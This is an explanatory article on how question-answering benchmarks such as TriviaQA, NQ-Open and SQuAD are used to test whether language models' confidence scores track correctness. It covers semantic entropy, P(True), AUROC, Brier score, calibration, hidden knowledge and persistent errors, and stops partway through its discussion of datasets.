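# Question-answering benchmarks as tests of whether language models know what they know

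## How questions with known answers are used to measure uncertainty

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of text continues. When someone asks a factual question, a model will usually produce a fluent answer whether or not it learned the fact in training, and a reader can rarely tell from the wording which answers to trust. Researchers in uncertainty quantification develop ways to give each answer a number that shows how far to rely on it. If that number is reliable, a system can use it to decide when to pass a doubtful answer to a person, look the fact up, or decline to answer.

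Researchers mostly use question-answering benchmarks to test whether a model's confidence scores are reliable. These benchmarks are collections of questions, each stored with an answer or a list of accepted answers, known as the reference answer. Benchmarks are ordinarily used to count how many questions a model gets right. To test uncertainty, researchers also record how confident the model was in each answer, then check whether it was less confident in the answers it got wrong.

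Researchers cannot check a model's uncertainty directly because they have no better measurement to compare it with. When a model puts an answer at 80%, they cannot look up the percentage it should have given, a difficulty that Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the "judge problem". They can observe whether the answer is correct, so they test the model's uncertainty against that instead. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, divide this test into three choices: a target that the uncertainty score should track (usually correctness), a criterion for deciding whether an answer meets the target, and a metric for how well the score tracks it. They note that papers often leave the criterion unstated and compare results based on different criteria.

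### The procedure

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) took 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which included trivia, life science and real Google searches. They withheld the background passages that some of the datasets supply, so the models had to answer from what they had learned in training. This is called closed-book question answering. When given the passages, the models made too few errors to study.

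The team drew one answer for grading at a temperature of 0.1. The temperature setting controls how often a model departs from its most probable wording, so a low value gives something close to its best guess. They then drew ten more answers to the same question at temperature 1, where the wording and sometimes the content vary, and computed the uncertainty from those ten.

GPT-4 then graded the answers. A grader decides whether an answer counts as correct, and it can be a string rule, a similarity score, a person or another language model. GPT-4 received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and its yes or no on whether the two answers meant the same became the correctness label. For example, when asked which European country has fado as its national music, Meta's Llama 2 Chat answered "Portugal", which matched the reference answer.

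Comparing a model's confidence with its correctness requires many questions. If a model assigns 80% confidence to an answer that turns out to be wrong, that estimate may still be accurate, since one in five such answers should be wrong. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) describes this comparison as measuring a rank correlation between uncertainty and error. Of the fourteen earlier evaluations it lists, eleven relied on question answering.

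### The main uncertainty methods

An uncertainty method assigns a number to how unsure a model is about an answer. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) lists nearly thirty. Some need the probabilities the model computes as it writes. Others use only the text, which matters because companies that sell access to a model often withhold those probabilities.

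The cheapest method reads off the probability of the answer itself. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every candidate for the next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the sequence probability of the answer $s$ to the question $x$:

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens already written. A low product means high uncertainty. The weakness is length: hardly any factor reaches 1, so nearly every extra token drags the product down. Two tokens at 0.7 each give 0.49. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give only 0.35, although the model was surer of every one of them. The length-normalised form averages the log-probabilities instead:

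$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

The ten-token answer has the higher average log-probability per token, equivalent to a probability of 0.9 per token against 0.7 for the other answer. Perplexity, which many papers report, is the exponential of the negative of this average. Averaging over tokens treats long answers as no more uncertain than short ones, as Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty*. That assumption may be false where the reference answer is just a name or date and a long reply is itself a sign of doubt.

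One answer reveals little about what else the model might have written. Sampling methods therefore put the same question several times and measure how much the answers scatter. The usual measure is entropy:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{s} p(s \mid x) \log p(s \mid x)$$

The entropy of a model's answers is zero when the model always gives the same answer, and it grows as the probability spreads over more alternatives. Nobody can list every possible answer, so researchers estimate entropy from a handful of samples. Plain entropy is flawed for factual questions because it counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as two different answers.

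Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, removes that defect. It is the entropy of the sampled answers after grouping those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a smaller language model that specialises in judging whether one sentence follows from another makes the decision. The probability of a group $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of its members, and the entropy runs over groups:

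$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate semantic entropy with the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the plain entropy is 0.94. Merging the two Paris answers leaves groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.33. If the second answer were "Rome" instead, no answers would be merged and both entropies would be 0.94. When a model's probabilities are unavailable, Farquhar and colleagues count how many sampled answers share each meaning. If seven of ten samples mean Paris and three mean Lyon, the groups get probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the semantic entropy is 0.61.

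The grouping step can wrongly separate answers that agree. When Farquhar and colleagues asked for the launch date of a British satellite television service, some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The grouping treated these as different meanings, so the answer was scored as uncertain even though all the samples agreed. Better grouping would not fix a second problem, which is that sampling measures consistency. A model that has learned a misconception and repeats it in all ten samples gets an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and aim to detect only arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. Chen and colleagues go further and argue that the mainstream methods are clustering algorithms with no access to the facts. That is a fair description of how sampling methods work. How much it matters depends on how often models are consistently wrong, which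 researchers can investigate by comparing scores with correctness labels.

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) proposed one version, in which the model answers a question, then receives the question again with its proposed answer and two options, true and false. P(True) is the probability it gives to "true". In the paper's experiments, on models from 2022, the values clustered around 50% and were poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding examples helped, and so did showing the model several of its other sampled answers before it judged one of them, at least on short-answer tasks. Vashurin and colleagues later found P(True) mostly no better than chance on two open models that were small by current standards, and suggested that size was the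 reason. When the probabilities are unavailable, a researcher can ask the true-or-false question repeatedly and use the share of "true" replies.

Stated confidence is a probability or percentage that the model writes when asked how sure it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared several ways of asking. The model could give its answer and its confidence together, or answer first and rate the answer in a second exchange. It could also choose a phrase such as "almost certain", which the researchers converted to a number with the help of a survey of 123 people. How they asked made a large difference. Requesting four guesses with a probability for each, in place of a single guess, cut the calibration error of GPT-3.5 on science exam questions from 0.234 to 0.065. (Calibration error is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy; its definition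 follows below.)

These methods measure different things and can't be used interchangeably. Chen and colleagues compared the 10% of questions that semantic entropy rated most uncertain with the 10% that P(True) rated most uncertain, using the same model and science dataset. Only 8% of the questions on either list were on both.

### Comparing confidence with correctness

Suppose a model answers six questions, and a grader marks three of the answers correct. The last column, which is used later, shows each confidence divided by two.

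| Answer | Correctness label | Confidence | Confidence halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| B | correct | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| C | incorrect | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| D | correct | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| E | incorrect | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| F | incorrect | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The most common score is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, and wager that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, write it in terms of uncertainty $g$:

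$$\text{AUROC} = P(g_i < g_j \mid i \text{ correct},\ j \text{ incorrect})$$

Pairing each of the three correct answers with each of the three incorrect ones gives nine pairs. A and B rank above all three incorrect answers, and D ranks above E and F but below C. The correct answer ranks higher in eight of the nine pairs, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the answers, it works for entropy as well as for percentages.

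The Brier score takes the numbers at face value. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that always gives 50% scores 0.25. For the six answers, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.04, 0.49, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.09, and their mean is about 0.158. More than half of the total comes from C, the confident mistake. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes.

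Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of answers given at 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error, usually shortened to ECE, measures departures from this. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps with weights for the number of answers in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

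Researchers choose how to divide the answers into bins. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten with equal numbers of answers. With little data, this choice can change the score greatly. Ten equal-width bins put each of the six answers in its own bin and give an error of 0.35. Two bins, split at 0.5, give 0.12, because three of the four answers in the upper bin are correct, which matches their average confidence of 0.75. Six answers are far too few for this score, and the same instability can affect any bin with only a few answers, even in a larger dataset.

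The prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR, comes closer to how someone might use the confidences. Discard the least confident answer, note the accuracy of the rest, discard the next, and so on. For the six answers, accuracy goes from 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.75, dips to 0.67 when the correct answer D drops out, then reaches 1. An ideal ordering would discard all three errors first and never dip. Discarding at random would leave accuracy at 0.5 on average. PRR sets the gain over random against the largest possible gain, measured as areas under the three curves:

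$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{method}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ideal}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

Adding up the gains at each step gives 1.52 for these confidences and 1.85 for the ideal order, so the PRR is 1.52 / 1.85, or about 0.82. A value of 0 means the method did no better than random discarding. Unlike AUROC, PRR can also be calculated from partial marks, so a researcher whose grader returns a similarity score doesn't need to choose a cut-off between correct and incorrect. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) stop discarding at 75% of the answers because a system that rejected everything would have no practical use.

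On questions with a single correct answer, Goloburda and colleagues report average PRRs across five models of 0.580 for sequence probability, 0.589 for semantic entropy and 0.611 for stated confidence. Sequence probability takes the least computation and scores only slightly lower than the others. The difference between methods depends on answer length. For outputs of one or two characters, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, Vashurin and colleagues measured 0.71 for sequence probability and 0.64 for semantic entropy. For outputs of more than 210 characters, the figures were 0.26 and 0.44. Repeated sampling, which semantic entropy requires, therefore seems worth the extra computation mainly when answers are long.

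### Ranking and calibration come apart

Now halve every confidence, as in the last column of the table. The order of the answers has not changed, so AUROC is still 8/9 and PRR is still 0.82. The Brier score rises from 0.158 to about 0.223. The model's average confidence was 62% for an accuracy of 50%, and it is now 31%. Someone who wanted to know which answers to double-check would be as well served as before. Someone who read the numbers as probabilities would be misled, since even the best answer now carries less than an even chance. (Calibration error gives contradictory verdicts here. With two bins it rises from 0.12 to 0.19, while with ten it falls from 0.35 to 0.31, one more reason not to trust it on small samples.)

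A model can also be perfectly calibrated while its confidence is useless for telling good answers from bad. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. Something similar happens in practice. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) does not highlight the best calibration errors in some of its results, because methods that flatten all the scores towards one value reach an error near zero even though those scores carry no information about individual answers.

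Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. Given a separate set of graded answers, a researcher can fit a curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. Entropies need such a conversion before their calibration can be measured, since an entropy of 0.61 is not a probability. Vashurin and colleagues recommend a curve that never reverses the order of two answers. Because such a curve keeps the method's order, it cannot correct a poor ranking.

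In one comparison in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, stated confidence and semantic entropy ranked the answers of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.785 and 0.790, but stated confidence had the larger calibration error, 0.117 against 0.072. On the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash, stated confidence ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.809 against 0.727. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) collected stated confidence from 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident, with confidence below its accuracy on all four types of question.

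A study that reports only ranking scores or only calibration scores gives an incomplete account of how well a method measures uncertainty. According to *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026), work on semantic entropy and related methods has mostly reported ranking scores such as AUROC and neglected calibration. These scores measure how well a method separates right answers from wrong ones, but not how often an answer with a given entropy will be right.

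## What a correct answer shows about what a model knows

Researchers usually take a high AUROC as the mark of a good uncertainty method, as *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes. It is tempting to read more into such a score and conclude that the model knows what it knows. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. Each question has one right answer.
2. The reference answer is that answer.
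3. The grader applies it correctly.
4. A wrong answer means that the model lacks the knowledge, and a right answer means that it has it.
5. The questions represent the cases people care about.

If all five premises are true, confidence that tracks correctness shows that a model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. The premise about missing knowledge is the only one about the model rather than the test, so it can be false even if every question is clear and the grader never makes a mistake.

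### Early experiments on self-knowledge

The first results were discouraging. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, studied three models of the time, T5, BART and GPT-2. They used questions with a limited set of candidate answers, either multiple-choice options or phrases from a passage, and turned the probability of each candidate $y$ into a confidence by dividing it by the total for all candidates:

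$$c(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)}$$

They left out questions with free-form answers because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and they had no good way to grade the variations.

On one group of multiple-choice datasets, T5 had an accuracy of 31% and a calibration error of 0.231. A version trained further on question answering reached 77% and 0.095. On a harder test, however, that version answered only 44% of the questions correctly, and its calibration error rose to 0.222. Most of its confidences were close to 0 or 1. For example, when asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, it put almost all its probability on respiration and almost none on photosynthesis. Further training, rescaled probabilities, paraphrased answers and extra background text together cut this version's calibration error on the first datasets from 0.095 to 0.044.

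Some recent small models are still badly overconfident. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a model that runs on users' devices and found that its confidence was near 100% almost regardless of its accuracy. The model made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about something that doesn't exist.

Kadavath and colleagues got much better results in 2022 by training models to predict their own success. They added an output for P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". Before proposing any answer, the model uses this output to estimate the probability that it will answer a question correctly. The team sampled 30 of the model's answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, and checked them against the reference answers. If 20 of the 30 were correct, the question entered the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10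 times labeled "I don't know", which trained the model to predict about 67%.

On trivia questions that were not in the training data, the largest model separated the questions it could usually answer from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864, and its P(IK) was well calibrated. The team then tested the same model on other kinds of tasks and compared it with a model trained on four tasks.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
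|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

Some of the ability learned from trivia carried over to other tasks, but ranking transferred better than calibration. On arithmetic, the model trained only on trivia ranked the questions well, yet its Brier score was more than four times that of the model with broader training. When it had to supply the last word of a passage, its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 50%, because its P(IK) was consistently low. Broader training also helped with school maths problems, which neither model had trained on.

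P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. This happened even though the team had trained the model to estimate P(IK) only on questions without added text.

A model could do well on this test without knowing anything about itself, by learning which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues checked for this with two models of the same size and design that were trained on different text. On the questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On those that only B answered correctly, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Each model was more confident than the other on the questions that only it answered correctly, but only by about six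 percentage points. Some of what P(IK) measures is specific to the model, but much of it is probably general difficulty. The same doubt applies to any uncertainty method with a high AUROC, unless researchers compare models that know different things.

Semantic entropy needs no training on graded answers. Kuhn and colleagues tested it in 2023 on 8,000 TriviaQA questions and about 8,000 from CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions that come with a passage to consult. With OPT, a family of openly available models, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. It works because the model's answers vary more in meaning when it is wrong. On TriviaQA, ten answers to the same question contained 1.89 different meanings on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Just counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79.

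The larger test by Farquhar and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2024, covered 30 combinations of six models and five datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (Google searches) and SVAMP (mathematical word problems). Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for plain entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier the team trained to predict correctness from the model's internal states. Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

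These experiments leave little doubt that uncertainty and error are correlated. But a correctness label is sometimes a poor guide to knowledge, and those cases determine whether the experiments also show that models know what they know.

### Lucky guesses

A correct answer may be a guess. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite number (a product of smaller whole numbers) between 1 and 100. A model that picks a number from that range at random will appear to know the answer about three-quarters of the time, because that is the share of numbers in the range that are composite.

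Guessing also limits how high a ranking score can go. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It knows 50 of the answers and gives them with 100% confidence. For each of the others it has narrowed the choice to two possibilities, so it picks one, reports 50% confidence, and ends up with 25 right and 25 wrong. Its self-knowledge is perfect and its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is only 0.83. The lucky answers have the same confidence as the unlucky ones, and each tie between them counts as half a win. (The 75 correct and 25 incorrect answers form 1,875 pairs, with 1,250 wins and 625 ties.)

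Semantic entropy achieved an AUROC of about 0.8, which could reflect a flawed uncertainty method, guesses whose uncertainty was measured accurately, or both. Calibration scores avoid this problem because a guess with 50% confidence should be right half the time. Researchers can also choose questions that are hard to guess, but this makes the dataset less like ordinary use.

### Facts that a model has stored but does not produce

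A wrong answer doesn't prove ignorance either, because models are sensitive to wording. Jiang and colleagues found that a model gave the correct option "devoted" a probability of 0.04 but its synonym "dedicated" 0.94. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, factual questions from the TriviaQA and SimpleQA datasets. When a model got a question wrong, they paraphrased it, varied the instructions and changed the sampling settings, without adding any hints. The model gave the right answer at least once for 62% of the questions it had first got wrong.

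That figure probably overstates how much the models knew, because one correct answer was enough to count a question as rescued. A model with a 5% chance of guessing right on each attempt would have a 40% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, and a 79% chance in thirty. On the typical rescued question, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%. Guessing probably doesn't explain every rescue, though, because new paraphrases rescued fewer and fewer of the remaining questions, whereas a steady rate of lucky guesses would eventually rescue nearly all of them.

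In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used a stricter method to test 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded, or stored in training, if the model could supply it when given the article's text up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it. Two questions followed the order of the article, such as where the band Oasis played its first show, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first show at that club. A model had eight attempts at each test and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were right.

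By this measure GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking (writing out intermediate steps before the answer) they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Rare facts were the main difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited, but it could recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and only 63.3% from the least visited. Reversing a question also made it harder to answer, except when the models could choose from several options. Ordinary rephrasing made no significant difference on average. This doesn't contradict the results of Kim and colleagues, since a new wording can help with one question and hurt with another.

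A model that failed just one of the four questions counted as not knowing the fact, so an ordinary benchmark, which asks once, would record fewer errors. But the experiment also gives cleaner evidence against the premise that a wrong answer means missing knowledge, because it compared the same model on the same question with and without thinking. When allowed to think, the models designed for it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. If the wrong answers had meant missing knowledge, thinking should rarely have corrected them, because the facts needed no chain of reasoning.

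Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge inside the model itself. They drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions on subjects that are hard to guess, such as a person's spouse or the author of a book, and added the reference answer if it had not come up. They then measured how well different scores ranked the candidates for each question:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer}}$$

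$K$ resembles an AUROC for a single question. Some of the scores, including P(True), used only the model's output probabilities. Another came from a probe, a simple classifier that Gekhman and colleagues trained to recognise correct answers from the values the model computes internally as it reads a question and an answer. If the probe ranks the answers better than any of the scores based on output probabilities, the model has what they call hidden knowledge.

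One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and in 1,000 attempts it never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". Its output probabilities ranked three of eight pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight and put "Volvo Buses" first.

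Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the probe's average $K$ was 40% higher than the best outside score's. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. The comparison somewhat favours the probe because it was trained on graded answers and the outside scores were not, so part of the gap may come from that training. But the probe could not simply have memorised the answers, because the team kept the test facts out of the training data.

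A model's confidence can accurately predict whether its answer is correct without reflecting what knowledge it has stored. If a model has encoded a fact but can't retrieve it, its answer is likely to be wrong, so low confidence earns a good score on a benchmark. That scoring is appropriate if the purpose is to warn users. But the score shows only that the model can predict how it will perform under the test conditions, not that low confidence marks a gap in what it learned. Researchers who want to measure knowledge uncertainty (uncertainty due to what a model has not learned) therefore need more than correctness labels.

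### Wrong answers that never change

Uncertainty methods rely on a model being unsure when it lacks knowledge, so their hardest case is a stable false belief. The model lacks the knowledge, but its semantic entropy is zero because it gives the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish this from confabulation, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For instance, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name one variant of a protein in some samples and a different variant in others.

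Nobody has a firm estimate of how common confabulations are. Farquhar and colleagues argue that they are a main type of error, because a classifier the team trained, which could in principle detect any kind of mistake, did worse than semantic entropy. This evidence is indirect at best, since the classifier may have been weak.

Kim and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They use "confabulation" for an error that no rewording of the question corrects, but the word means nearly the opposite in the *Nature* paper, so "persistent error" is a clearer name. The models made persistent errors on 36% of the questions they first got wrong. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know", that share fell to 4%, and the models expressed uncertainty at least once on another 32%. The models thus seem to have made most of the persistent errors because the original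 prompt didn't invite them to say they didn't know.

The errors that remained after rewording were harder to detect. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed 50% of them on average, compared with 36% of the errors that rewording could correct, though the results varied greatly between detectors. Methods based on the model's internal states performed best on persistent errors, and those based on its stated confidence performed worst.

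These shares do not show how often semantic entropy misses errors. A model can keep getting a question wrong but give a different wrong answer each time, which semantic entropy would flag. A model can also give the same wrong answer each time researchers repeat a question, as they do to measure semantic entropy, but stop making the error when they rephrase it. To find out how often semantic entropy misses errors, studies of both models would need to count the questions on which repeated samples agree and are wrong.

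Chen and colleagues see stable errors as a sign that the whole approach is mistaken. They argue that the methods measure only agreement, but this argument is weaker for P(True) than for semantic entropy, since P(True) needs only one answer. They call P(True) "implicit clustering" because answers with high and low scores form separate groups in the model's internal states. But P(True) is computed from those states, so some separation is expected whether or not the score tracks the truth. They exempt classifiers trained on correctness labels from their criticism, since these learn from an outside standard.

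Defenders of the existing methods can reply that uncertainty is supposed to measure belief. If a model has learned a falsehood from its training data, a faithful method should report high confidence, and the fault is the model's. Chen and colleagues answer that such a method is of little use as a safeguard, and that researchers who score methods against correctness labels have already chosen truth as the target. They have a point about current practice, but the objection still identifies a real limit of the benchmarks. A low AUROC can mean that the method measured the model's confidence wrongly or that the model was confidently wrong, and the score alone doesn't show which.

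There is also a practical reply, that agreement is a good enough guide. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, accept that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee a correct answer, especially where the training data are consistently wrong, but maintain that it remains a reliable indicator of errors for now. The results for semantic entropy support them. How far a user can rely on agreement also depends on how accurate the model is to begin with. Suppose a model's samples all agree on 90% of the questions it gets right and on 30% of those it gets wrong. If it is right 70% of the time, an answer on which the samples agree has an 88% chance of being correct:

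$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.3} = 0.875$$

If the model is right only 20% of the time, the chance falls to 43%. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how many of the answers are right. The difficult questions in the study by Gekhman and colleagues are close to the second case. The models' single best guesses were right 21.2% of the time on these questions, and taking the most common of 1,000 answers raised this only to 22.0%.

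Chen and colleagues add that a good average can hide the errors that matter most, because easy cases dominate it. They recommend that researchers set a threshold that flags fewer than one in a thousand correct answers, and report what share of the errors it catches. This test needs several thousand correct answers to be meaningful, far more than the 400 questions per dataset that Farquhar and colleagues used. It also focuses on the answers with the highest uncertainty, whereas stable false beliefs have the lowest. A simpler check would be to report the share of errors among the answers that a method rates as most certain.

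## The datasets in common use and how they were made

How a dataset was built determines whether each question has one right answer, whether the reference answer is correct, and whether the questions resemble the cases people care about. Researchers who study uncertainty mostly use datasets made for other purposes, such as testing reading comprehension, and those purposes still affect the results.

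A dataset suits these tests if its answers are short, because a grader can compare short answers easily. In the datasets that Ielanskyi and colleagues examined, most reference answers were one or two words long. The answers should also be facts that anyone can check, and the questions should be clear enough that variation in a model's answers reflects its uncertainty rather than different readings of the question.

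The model also has to get some questions right and others wrong. Suppose it answers 400 questions and makes 20 errors. Each error accounts for a twentieth of the pairs that AUROC compares, so moving one error from the lowest confidence to the highest lowers the score by 0.05. That is about half the gap that Farquhar and colleagues found between semantic entropy and plain entropy. With 200 errors, the same change would lower the score by only 0.005.

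| Dataset | Who or what produced the questions | Where the reference answers come from | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia enthusiasts | Trivia websites, with alternative names from Wikipedia | 95,956 |
| Natural Questions | People searching Google | Annotators reading a Wikipedia page | 323,045 |
| SQuAD | Crowd workers reading a Wikipedia paragraph | A phrase in the paragraph | 107,785, plus 53,775 unanswerable ones in version 2.0 |
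| CoQA | Crowd workers talking about a passage | The other person in the conversation | About 127,000 |
| PopQA | Templates | Wikidata, a public database of facts | About 14,000 |
| SciQ | Crowd workers reading science textbooks | The same workers | About 13,700 |
| BioASQ | Biomedical experts | The same experts, citing research articles | Grows every year |
| SimpleQA | Paid trainers | Two trainers who agreed | 4,326 |
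| AA-Omniscience | An AI agent reading authoritative sources | Those sources | 6,000 |

### Quiz questions and search queries

Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built TriviaQA as a reading test. They took questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, then searched the web and Wikipedia for documents containing each answer. They kept 95,956 questions for which they found such documents, and also released an unfiltered set of 110,495. Researchers testing uncertainty usually discard the documents and ask the question alone.

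One question asks for the genre of a best-selling book and video franchise named after the American Callan Pinckney. The reference answer is "Fitness", but "exercise" would be just as good. TriviaQA partly solves this problem with lists of accepted answers. When the answer is the title of a Wikipedia article, as about 93% were in a sample of 200 questions, Joshi and colleagues also accept the alternative names that Wikipedia records. For numbers and free-form phrases they accept only the trivia site's answer, so string matching is more likely to mark correct answers of these kinds wrong.

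Quiz writers know the answer before they write the question, and they tend to add clues. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, note that such questions contain hints that would be missing if the writer wanted to know the answer. For example, a TriviaQA question about what L. Frank Baum called his home in Hollywood mentions that he wrote *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, which hints at the answer, "Ozcot". Another asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement of Utah and founded Salt Lake City, although the last fact alone identifies Brigham Young. Extra clues make a question less ambiguous, which helps an uncertainty test, but they also make it easier, so models make fewer errors to study.

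Natural Questions, which Google researchers released in 2019, uses queries that people typed into Google. According to *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020), annotators saw each query with a related Wikipedia page. They marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short answer, usually one or more names. If the page had no answer, they recorded that. Each of the 307,373 training questions has labels from one annotator, and each question in the smaller development and test sets has labels from five.

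Lee and colleagues made the version of Natural Questions now known as NQ-Open, which uncertainty researchers generally use. They dropped the Wikipedia pages and kept only questions with a short answer of at most five tokens, because longer answers tended to look like extracts from the page. The 3,610 development questions that remained, out of 7,830, became the usual test set. One question asks what the "zip" in "zip code" stands for, and the reference answer is "Zone Improvement Plan".

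These queries are closer to real use than quiz questions, because the people who typed them didn't know the answers. But people who don't know an answer often can't tell how much detail their question needs, and the annotators couldn't ask them what they meant. The annotator chose one reading, and the reference answer records what one Wikipedia page said at the time. The grader can therefore reject a good answer because it fits a different reading of the query or reflects a later change. Other researchers have since built datasets such as AmbigQA and MAQA for questions with more than one defensible answer.

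### Questions about a passage

People wrote SQuAD's questions while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph, and the answer to each question had to be a phrase in that paragraph. Srivastava and Memon (2024), in *Towards Robust Evaluation*, count 107,785 questions in the first version, from 2016. The questions are a sensible reading test when the paragraph is supplied, but some are impossible to understand without it. One asks which AAA auto club, besides the Automobile Club of Southern California, "chose to simplify the divide". The answer is the California State Automobile Association, but the question doesn't explain what the divide is.

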